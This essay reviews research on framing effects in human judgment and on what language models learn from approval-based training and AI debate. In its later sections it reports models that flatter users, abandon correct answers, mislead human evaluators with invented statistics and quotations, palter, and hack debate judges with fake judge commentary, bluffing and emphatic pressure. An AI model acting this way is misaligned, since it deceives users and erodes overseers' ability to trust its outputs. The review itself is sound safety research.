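A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, partly in response to how someone asks it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the evidence that many preferences are of this kind. Some of it came from an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets such as this one:

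| Bet | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

Gamblers chose between two bets, each with an expected gain of 9 chips, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

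Naming a price for a bet seems to draw people's attention to amounts of money. They start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds, but pay more attention to the odds when choosing between bets. In a later study, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass instead of money.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit these findings, but the preference reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Judges of value questions rarely get that kind of feedback.

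Slovic describes another experiment that comes closer to a debate. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to favour the option that is better on the most important feature, a choice that is also easy to justify, while filling in a number forces them to trade one feature off against the other.

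A debate usually ends with the judge choosing a side, and this format may favour the side supported by the most prominent consideration, even if both debaters speak plainly. If the judge had to set a budget instead, they might lean the other way, and neither answer is obviously the judge's real preference.

Slovic endorses the view that people who elicit values should think of themselves as architects helping to build those values, rather than archaeologists uncovering existing ones. On informed consent, he discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that if doctors help construct their patients' preferences when they describe the options, they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. The reward for a debater trained to win includes no such requirement.

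### What arbitrary numbers can do

Preferences can also form around numbers that have nothing to do with the choice. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average price of about $70. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something.

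Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth. But the digits hardly affected which product students preferred, since more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

In other experiments, Ariely and colleagues paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. The participants had already heard a sample, so they knew what they were pricing. Those who first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds or in an auction. Bids did move closer together within each group, whose members had all seen the same starting number. Judges might similarly agree with each other merely because they heard the same opening speech.

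In one of the experiments, participants saw payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each with a different noise. By the last noise, everyone had seen all three figures, but those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45. A debater that names a number first may therefore keep some advantage after its opponent names another, although simultaneous openings would remove this advantage.

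Most participants were students at one university, and the groups were small. Other economists have since found weaker anchoring when they repeated such experiments. In the original work, the anchor also made no detectable difference to how participants ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus. Still, in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three researchers suggest that people may not reliably know whether they like even a familiar activity.

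These experiments support only part of the defence. If a student had no fixed value for the keyboard, the digits did not distort one. Even so, few people would defend paying an extra $40 because of their social security number. People can form a preference in a bad way even when there is no correct preference to compare it with.

### When a frame supplies a reason

Decision theorists usually require a person's choices to stay the same when only the description of the outcomes changes. Tversky and Kahneman, who devised the disease problem, considered this requirement indispensable even though people routinely violate it. Someone who violates it can lose money. Suppose a hospital would pay to switch from plan A to plan B when B is described one way, and pay to switch back when B is described another way. It could pay repeatedly and end up with the plan it started with.

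The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in his book *Frame It Again* (2020), argues that the requirement has exceptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter so that his becalmed fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his people, but he would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If o is that act, A is failing his people, and F₁ and F₂ are the two descriptions, his preferences are

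F₁(o) > A > F₂(o).

Bermúdez thinks preferences that depend on how a choice is described can be rational, because people choose for reasons and different descriptions bring out different reasons. Someone who considered a complicated choice under only one description would miss some of those reasons. He finds the same pattern in public disputes, such as the one over whether a tax on inheritance is a "death tax".

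He does not defend every framing effect. In the classic experiments, people often fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, and they tend to back away from their answers when someone points this out. Agamemnon, by contrast, knows that both descriptions are true of the same act and is moved by each.

One objection is that Agamemnon still has to act, and his two frames explain why he is torn but not which reason should prevail. Some critics of Bermúdez see the problem as a conflict between values. Resolving it, on their view, requires principles for combining those values, and they point out that the leading formal models of choice include none.

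Who chooses the frames also matters. Bermúdez's ideal reasoner steps back from a familiar description, imagines others and holds several in mind at once, but a judge in a debate receives descriptions from debaters that each benefit from a different verdict. Because the judge hears two sides, a debate is still closer to that ideal than advice from a single speaker, provided the opponent supplies the description the first debater avoided.

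### What a speaker's wording can reveal

Bermúdez's argument mainly concerns emphasis framing. A different argument supports some responses to equivalency framing, which presents the same facts in different words. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions. They call descriptions information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from that choice.

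Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short proof. Let C be some relevant fact, such as that a drug works better than the usual treatment. If speakers are more likely to use wording "A" when C is true than when it is false, then a listener should consider C more probable after hearing "A" than after hearing the alternative, "B".

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors say "80% survive" instead of "20% die" in 70% of cases where the drug is better than usual, and in 40% of cases where it is not. A patient who initially thinks both cases equally likely is then sensible to respond to the wording, and should put the chance that the drug is better at 64% after hearing "80% survive" and at 33% after hearing "20% die".

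Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea for minced beef. Calling it "75% lean" may imply that beef is typically less lean, which would be a reason to rate this beef more highly. Leong and colleagues (2017) contrast this account with theories in which the word "lean" simply brings favourable thoughts to mind first. Sher and McKenzie see strong evidence that speakers leak relevant information when they describe a single proportion, as in the beef example, but are less sure that leakage explains choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem.

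This defence weakens when the speaker is a debater trained to win. If a debater assigned to support the drug always says "80% survive", whether or not the drug is better than usual, the wording carries no information about C and the judge should stay at 50%. A judge who still moves to 64%, as would be reasonable if an ordinary doctor were speaking, makes a mistake that benefits the debater. Wording could remain informative if debaters chose their own sides and their choices reflected what they knew.

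### How far framing moves moral judgments

Philosophers disagree about whether framing effects undermine moral intuitions. A typical experiment gives different groups the same moral dilemma in different words. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a dilemma in which Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but doing so would put a fisherman in its path. The researchers worded the question in terms of either the people saved or the people killed.

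Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so people need further grounds for trusting them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the evidence does not show enough unreliability to cause problems for moral philosophy. Other defenders of intuition estimate that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. Their critics dispute these estimates and say that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were right.

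McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described options in moral problems by either their good or their bad outcomes. They found a moderate overall effect, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. If a change of wording shifted every judge's leaning by that much, a 50–50 split would become about 69–31. The result probably overstates the true effect, because the experiments came from published articles and researchers publish clear effects more readily than null results.

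Both camps could cite a shift of that size. About 81% of the judges in this illustration would give the same verdict under either wording, which suggests that most moral judgments are fairly stable. But a debater would gain 19 percentage points from the wording alone.

Most experiments of this kind compare groups, so they cannot show how many individuals would change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, instead had the same people respond to both versions, using four types of moral framing. They argued that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. People who see both versions might still be more consistent than judges who see only one, since they can notice that the two are equivalent.

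### Testing for exploitation with a scarce drug

If some reframing is legitimate, researchers need a way to identify it. In a redescription test, they reword the debate in equivalent terms and check whether the verdict stays the same. In an addition test, they check whether the new frame brings in a relevant consideration. In an endorsement test, they show the judge both frames and ask whether the judge stands by the verdict. The addition test comes closest to the definition of framing exploitation.

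An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. A hospital has 100 courses of a drug and 200 patients who will die without it. One debater argues for treating those who have waited longest, and the other for treating the youngest.

| Policy | Survive | Die | Average years gained per survivor | Total life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait first | 70 | 130 | 10 | 700 |
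| Youngest first | 60 | 140 | 25 | 1,500 |

**Lives and deaths.** The debater arguing for the youngest patients would rather compare 140 deaths with 130 than 60 survivors with 70. The difference is ten people either way, but 70 survivors is a sixth more than 60, while 130 deaths is only a fourteenth fewer than 140, so the queue's advantage may look smaller in terms of deaths. If the change of wording reverses the verdict, the redescription test flags it, and so does the addition test, because the judge has learned no new fact. The result of the endorsement test depends on the judge, who might feel tricked and return to the original verdict, or might say that the deaths were a useful reminder that most patients die under both policies.

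When the same debater points out that its policy gains 800 more life-years, it adds a consideration that most people would accept as relevant, so the argument passes the addition test, at least the first time the judge hears it. It may still fail the redescription test, because "1,500 life-years against 700" is equivalent to "25 years for each of 60 people against 10 years for each of 70". A judge who favours the youngest only when comparing totals is responding partly to the wording, even though the debater has raised a good point.

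The other debater replies that the hospital would treat people unfairly if it passed over those who had waited longest. The first debater calls the queue a record of who happened to fall ill first. These descriptions are not equivalent, so the redescription test does not apply. The addition test requires someone to decide whether waiting time matters at all, and a person who cares only about saving lives or life-years might say it does not. The test would then settle part of the dispute that the judge was supposed to decide.

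Suppose the debater for the youngest opens by mentioning that the hospital's physiotherapy programme gained 90 life-years last year. That figure is irrelevant to how to divide the drug, but it may make 800 life-years seem enormous. The redescription test can miss this effect, because restating the two policies in equivalent words leaves the number in place. To detect it, the researcher would have to remove the number and compare verdicts. The addition test flags the number immediately. The endorsement test may miss it, because the judge may sincerely stand by the verdict without knowing that the number influenced it.

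| Move | Redescription test | Addition test | Endorsement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths instead of lives | Flags it if the verdict changes | Flags it | Depends on the judge |
| Life-years | May flag the choice between totals and individual gains | Clears it | Depends on the judge |
| Fairness of the queue | Does not apply | Depends on whether waiting matters | Depends on the judge |
| Irrelevant opening number | Can miss it | Flags it | Can miss it |

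The redescription test is the easiest to run because it only requires agreement that two descriptions are equivalent. But it detects little beyond the effects of wording, and it can count a sensible inference from a speaker's choice of words as an error.

The addition test covers more cases but requires someone to decide what is relevant. It also allows some selective emphasis. A debater arguing for the youngest patients could mention life-years, omit that the hospital had promised treatment to the patients at the front of the queue, and still pass, because life-years are a relevant consideration. The researcher would need to check what the speech omitted as well as what it added.

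The endorsement test leaves the weighing of values to the judge, which suits questions without a correct answer. But it takes more of the judge's time, and someone must first identify the competing frame. That person also chooses the order of the frames and the wording of the final question, and both choices could help create the preference that the judge then endorses. A judge may also find both frames compelling and remain torn.

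The choice of test would affect how much exploitation a developer found in the same debates, especially for arguments like the one about life-years. If a judge switches to treating the youngest after hearing that argument, and stands by the verdict after also considering the queue, calling the switch exploitation comes close to saying that life-years should have counted for less.

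## What training on human approval has done to language models

Framing exploitation is hard to measure directly, but developers have trained many language models on human approval, and researchers have studied what those models learned. The best-known result is sycophancy, which means telling people what they like or already believe at the expense of accuracy. If rewarding approval taught assistants to do this, rewarding debaters for winning verdicts might teach them to exploit judges' sensitivity to framing. Sycophancy and framing exploitation are different behaviors, so the relevance of each study depends on exactly what its models learned to do.

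### From ratings to behaviour

Preference training starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers first, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people will pick. In the common Bradley–Terry version, people choose answer y over answer y′ with probability

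σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where r is the score and σ is again the logistic function. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the time raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. The gap in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41β), where β is again how strongly training pushes the model towards reward. At β = 5, a model's rate of agreeing with the mistake would rise from 20% to about 65%.

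Now suppose that raters strongly dislike one in ten of the agreeing answers, perhaps because the flattery is too obvious, and choose those answers over a correction only 1% of the time. On average, agreeing answers would score slightly lower than corrections, and very light training would make agreement a little rarer. At β = 5, though, the model would end up agreeing about 63% of the time, because training removes the agreeing answers that raters dislike and makes the other nine in ten more common. Shapira and colleagues point out that harder training can reverse the direction of a change in this way.

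### Agreement and where it comes from

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

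To look for a cause, the researchers used GPT-4 to label how the answers differed on 23 features in 15,000 pairs that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

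Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored below the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions. These raters were judging answers to someone else's mistaken belief, so they had no view of their own to defend.

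Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms measured. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (quoted in Willison 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A debate verdict is also short-term feedback, because the judge gives it as soon as the speeches end. However,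 this is a company's account of one update, and it cannot separate the effect of the feedback from everything else that changed.

Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence about causes. Shapira and colleagues took many prompts that contained a mistake and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of n answers, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

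*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. It separates two habits that researchers often count together. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The second is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason. Every version with further training did this more often than the base models, which mostly kept their answers.

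Some models learned to give in before preference training began. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues tested mainly small models on multiple-choice questions, without letting them reason first, so larger assistants may differ. But the results show that a model can pick up the habit by imitating good answers, before anyone rewards it for approval. A debater could likewise learn to use framing by imitating human debaters, and training on verdicts would then only have to strengthen the habit.

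In the same experiments, just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as far towards it as a professor's endorsement did. Further training made models much more confident, so they changed their answers less often even when a claim moved them just as far. A judge model that rarely changes its verdict may therefore still be sensitive to framing in close cases.

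In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and complained that researchers do not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Their setup is unusually close to debate. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers first trained the model to imitate answers and arguments from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They then trained it to score well with one of two reward models, which imitated either human judgments collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More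 Truthful Answers* or the general preferences of chatbot users.

In a separate programming task, training rewarded programs that passed their two easiest tests, which roughly matched how people checked the code. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
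|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from a debate study | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

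In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations from the passage. The original model also made up evidence, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. Training made its arguments more consistent and their flaws subtler. Wen and colleagues did not find the model redescribing the questions, but these left little room for reframing because each had two fixed answers, one of them correct.

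The programs support the prediction that training leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried, and they were also harder to read. Neither change involves framing, though.

### True statements that mislead

Paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, is a closer match for selective emphasis. A financial adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured paltering along with empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction.

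In the main test, the model acted as a shopping assistant and the customer asked about a product feature. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the model had information showing that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate questions about the model's beliefs suggested that it had stopped reporting the facts faithfully, rather than become confused about them.

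Paltering also became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping test, and more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each habit reduced the benefit people got from their purchases. The estimated loss from paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed a little over 0.5. Selective truths had become more harmful than unsupported claims, perhaps because they gave customers less reason to be suspicious.

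The increases were much smaller on political questions, which are more relevant here. Paltering rose by 4.1%, empty rhetoric by 6.1% and weasel words by 9.8%. The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned them, and although it agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, the raters hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people cannot agree on whether a statement palters, a judge is unlikely to penalise paltering consistently.

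The researchers also found an effect that required no extra training. When they added a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint to political prompts, paltering by one larger Llama model rose from 0% to 19% of its answers, and empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%. Giving a model a side to defend may therefore produce many of the selectively emphasized speeches that training on verdicts could reinforce.

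### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) came closer to debate than these experiments, in which assistants had no rival. El and Zou trained models to write messages that an audience would choose over another message. The models advertised products, campaigned for political candidates and wrote social media posts about news stories. For each task, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought and picked one version. Training reinforced the version that the majority preferred. In the variant shown in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

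| Share of messages with this problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in advertisements | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

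El and Zou emphasise relative increases, including a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, but most of the changes were small in absolute terms, and Llama's posts became more accurate. The gains in persuasion were also modest, with the trained models winning between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons against the untrained model. Real people chose the trained Llama model's advertisements 56.2% of the time, so its advantage did not depend entirely on quirks of the simulated audience.

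Most of these problems are falsehoods. One advertisement mentioned a made-up silicone case, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The populist rhetoric is closer to framing. Before training, a message called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training, the message described the candidate as standing up to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new message divides the election into two camps and makes the threat from one of them the central issue. This is emphasis framing, even if the message also makes a disputed claim about the other side.

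The results do not show that the misleading content caused the wins. In the variant without audience comments, misrepresentation in Qwen's advertisements rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet the trained model won only 50.08% of its comparisons. Some of the increase may have been a side effect of the training rather than a strategy that helped the model win.

### How far the analogy with debate goes

The analogy between assistants and debaters is strongest in how they are rewarded, since both learn from people's judgments or from models that imitate those judgments. Wen and colleagues even used judgments from a debate study. Preference training is also a kind of contest, since raters choose between two answers, and El and Zou's audiences chose between two messages.

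Nobody rebutted the models' claims in these contests. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were not told which quotation the model had invented, and no competing seller pointed out that the case was not made of silicone. The experiments therefore resemble consultancy more than debate, which is the main reason not to treat their results as predictions about debaters. The lack of rebuttal is also why both Sharma and colleagues and Wen and colleagues mention debate as a possible way to help human evaluators.

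Flattery also works differently when there are two sides. If a judge already leans towards banning a rally, the debater arguing for the ban can praise the judge's caution, but the same praise would hurt the debater arguing against it. A model that plays both sides might still learn to flatter whenever it is on the judge's side, and verdicts would then drift towards what judges already believed. Unlike an assistant, which can please every user by agreeing, the model could not win every debate this way.

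The debater on the other side can't agree with the judge's conclusion, but it can describe its own position in terms of the judge's values, for example by calling the rally a supervised march instead of an unrestricted protest. Sycophancy in assistants might therefore be a poor guide to how much framing to expect from debaters, because an assistant that can simply agree has less need to reframe.

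Users often reveal their views to an assistant, but a debater may see only the question and the other speeches, so it may not know what the judge thinks. If the judge stays the same throughout training, the debater could still learn its general leanings. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because raters reward agreement with their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but if they are right, a debater would have an especially strong incentive to appeal to the beliefs of a judge with a strong opinion.

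The studies provide better evidence that training on human approval leads models to state falsehoods and emphasize facts selectively than that it leads them to reframe issues. Reframing is harder for an opponent to answer. A candidate accused of being part of an "assault on our Constitution" can deny it, but the denial keeps the election about the Constitution.

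## What debaters trained to win have learned so far

Several research teams have rewarded AI debaters for winning debates against an opponent. The debates covered reading comprehension, mathematics and programming, where reference answers show whether the winning side was right. The results show which tactics this reward has encouraged, but not how much framing to expect on value questions.

The teams measured success by judge accuracy, which is how often the judge decides correctly, and, in the proposer-and-critic form, by solution accuracy, which is how often the proposed solution is right. Solution accuracy matters more to a developer who will keep only the trained proposer, and it does not always rise and fall with judge accuracy.

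### Early gains on reading comprehension

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used best-of-n selection instead of training its debaters, choosing the most persuasive of up to 16 versions of each argument. In debate, language-model judges who could not read the story were right 76% of the time, and human judges 88%. In consultancy, the figures were 54% and 78%. With model judges, stronger selection for persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

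Arnesen and colleagues then improved judge accuracy by training the debaters, which Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried and failed to do in 2023. Their debaters started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make their judge more accurate.

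The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and its second speech mostly repeated quotations from its first. The debaters' methods also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters probably had not just learned one judge's quirks, though they could still have learned a weakness that both judges share.

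Quoting more does not always mean giving better evidence. In one debate, two copies of the trained model argued over why a family was travelling together through space. One quoted a grandfather on the hundred million dollars he had made, as proof that the family was travelling for money. The other quoted a plan to have many children, as proof that they were missionaries. Both stretched a character's words to fit an assigned answer, and each accused the other of misreading.

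Such accusations seem to have made little difference. The judge's accuracy averaged 77% in debates and 75% when the model wrote each side's speeches without seeing the other side's. Debates with one speech per side also produced the same accuracy as debates with two. Most of the benefit apparently came from showing the judge the evidence for both answers. That helps against selective omission, but countering a frame may require a direct reply, and these debaters either replied poorly or had a judge who made little use of their replies.

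Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared styles of persuasion more directly. They left the model unchanged and evolved the instructions that told it how to argue. The instructions belonged to seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the researchers discarded the half of each family that won least, and a model wrote variations on the rest. The exception was a control family that they kept deliberately inept by discarding the half that won most.

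In an example run with a small Qwen model, the rational instructions improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. That is a single run, and because each family replaced only its own losers, it does not show how far deception would have spread in open competition. In another run, instructions that won more debates also produced more accurate verdicts on new questions. Selection for winning can therefore make debates more informative on average and still favour deception among the most successful instructions. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

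### Mathematics with and without a critic

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so from then on the judge was supervising a more capable model.

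The researchers compared three sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Comparison with reference answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge's approval as the reward and using the true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the ranking because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

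The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked, keeping it near that level for many more steps. Without a critic, accuracy fell while rewards kept rising. That stability would be valuable on questions without reference answers, where a developer cannot tell when to stop training.

The proposer that faced no critic learned to insert commentary that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge never changed, the proposer's writing must have caused it to check less.

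Proposers that faced a critic did not develop these habits, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critics mainly learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. Each vote adds 0.125 to the reward, so training can reinforce a tactic that almost never wins the debate.

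Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did, even though they were told to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. Critics told to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward also overrode bad instructions. Proposers told to give wrong answers stopped doing so and became about as accurate as the others. Training might also override an instruction to avoid slanted framing if slanted framing won debates.

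Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critics to get these results. In preliminary runs without word limits, critics wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, and solution accuracy collapsed. This experience led them to think that judge hacking is probably the default unless developers restrict the players somehow. Even within a limit of 150 words, critics used bold type and emphatic language. In a separate account of the experiment, they describe critics that tried to identify specific mistakes but also used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

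They found no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which debaters forget how to counter old tricks. When they matched critics and proposers from slightly different stages of one training run, both sides improved at first and then seemed to level off. The comparison covered only neighbouring stages, so it might have missed slower cycles.

### When the judge is easier to sway

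Kenton and colleagues tested a less capable judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. The valid critiques mostly caught the proposer's copying errors.

Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised the accuracy of solutions nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique, and the judge paid more attention to mathematical details. But the proposer used the rebuttal partly to write in capital letters and make accusations against the critic. A reply can evidently improve verdicts even while both sides argue in a worse style, which is consistent with competing frames partly canceling out.

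Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which another team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The proposers became more accurate, and the critics learned to exploit the judge with unfounded criticism, repeatedly calling solutions inadequate in strong, emotive language. A small Llama judge began to reject many more correct solutions. Wrongful rejections also rose when the same Qwen model served as judge, but more slowly.

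In the longer version of that experiment, critics sometimes said in their first speech that a solution appeared correct, then condemned it in their last, when the proposer had no turn left to answer. They had learned to use the order of the speeches as well as their content. On a value question, a debater might similarly save its most effective frame for the end. The published curves come from one random seed, so the details could differ in other runs.

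Proposers improved even though the judge turned down more correct work. This is possible because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so a correct solution only has to do better than a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harsh critic cuts the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 80% to 30%, and of wrong solutions from 40% to 10%. If half the solutions are correct, judge accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Correct solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, but the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, so the proposer keeps learning mathematics more slowly.

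On value questions, a developer would see only the extra rejections, which could also mean that critics had found better objections.

The two experiments reached different conclusions about judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues suggest some reasons. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and its judge could already check most solutions, so both had less room to improve. Kenton and colleagues believe this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason. These differences make it hard to tell how much of the bad criticism came from the debate rules and how much from the models.

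### Selecting speeches without training

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, examined the same pressures using best-of-n. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker judge model scored the debates. The researchers could then calculate how accurate the chosen solutions would be if the proposer, the critic or both selected from more attempts.

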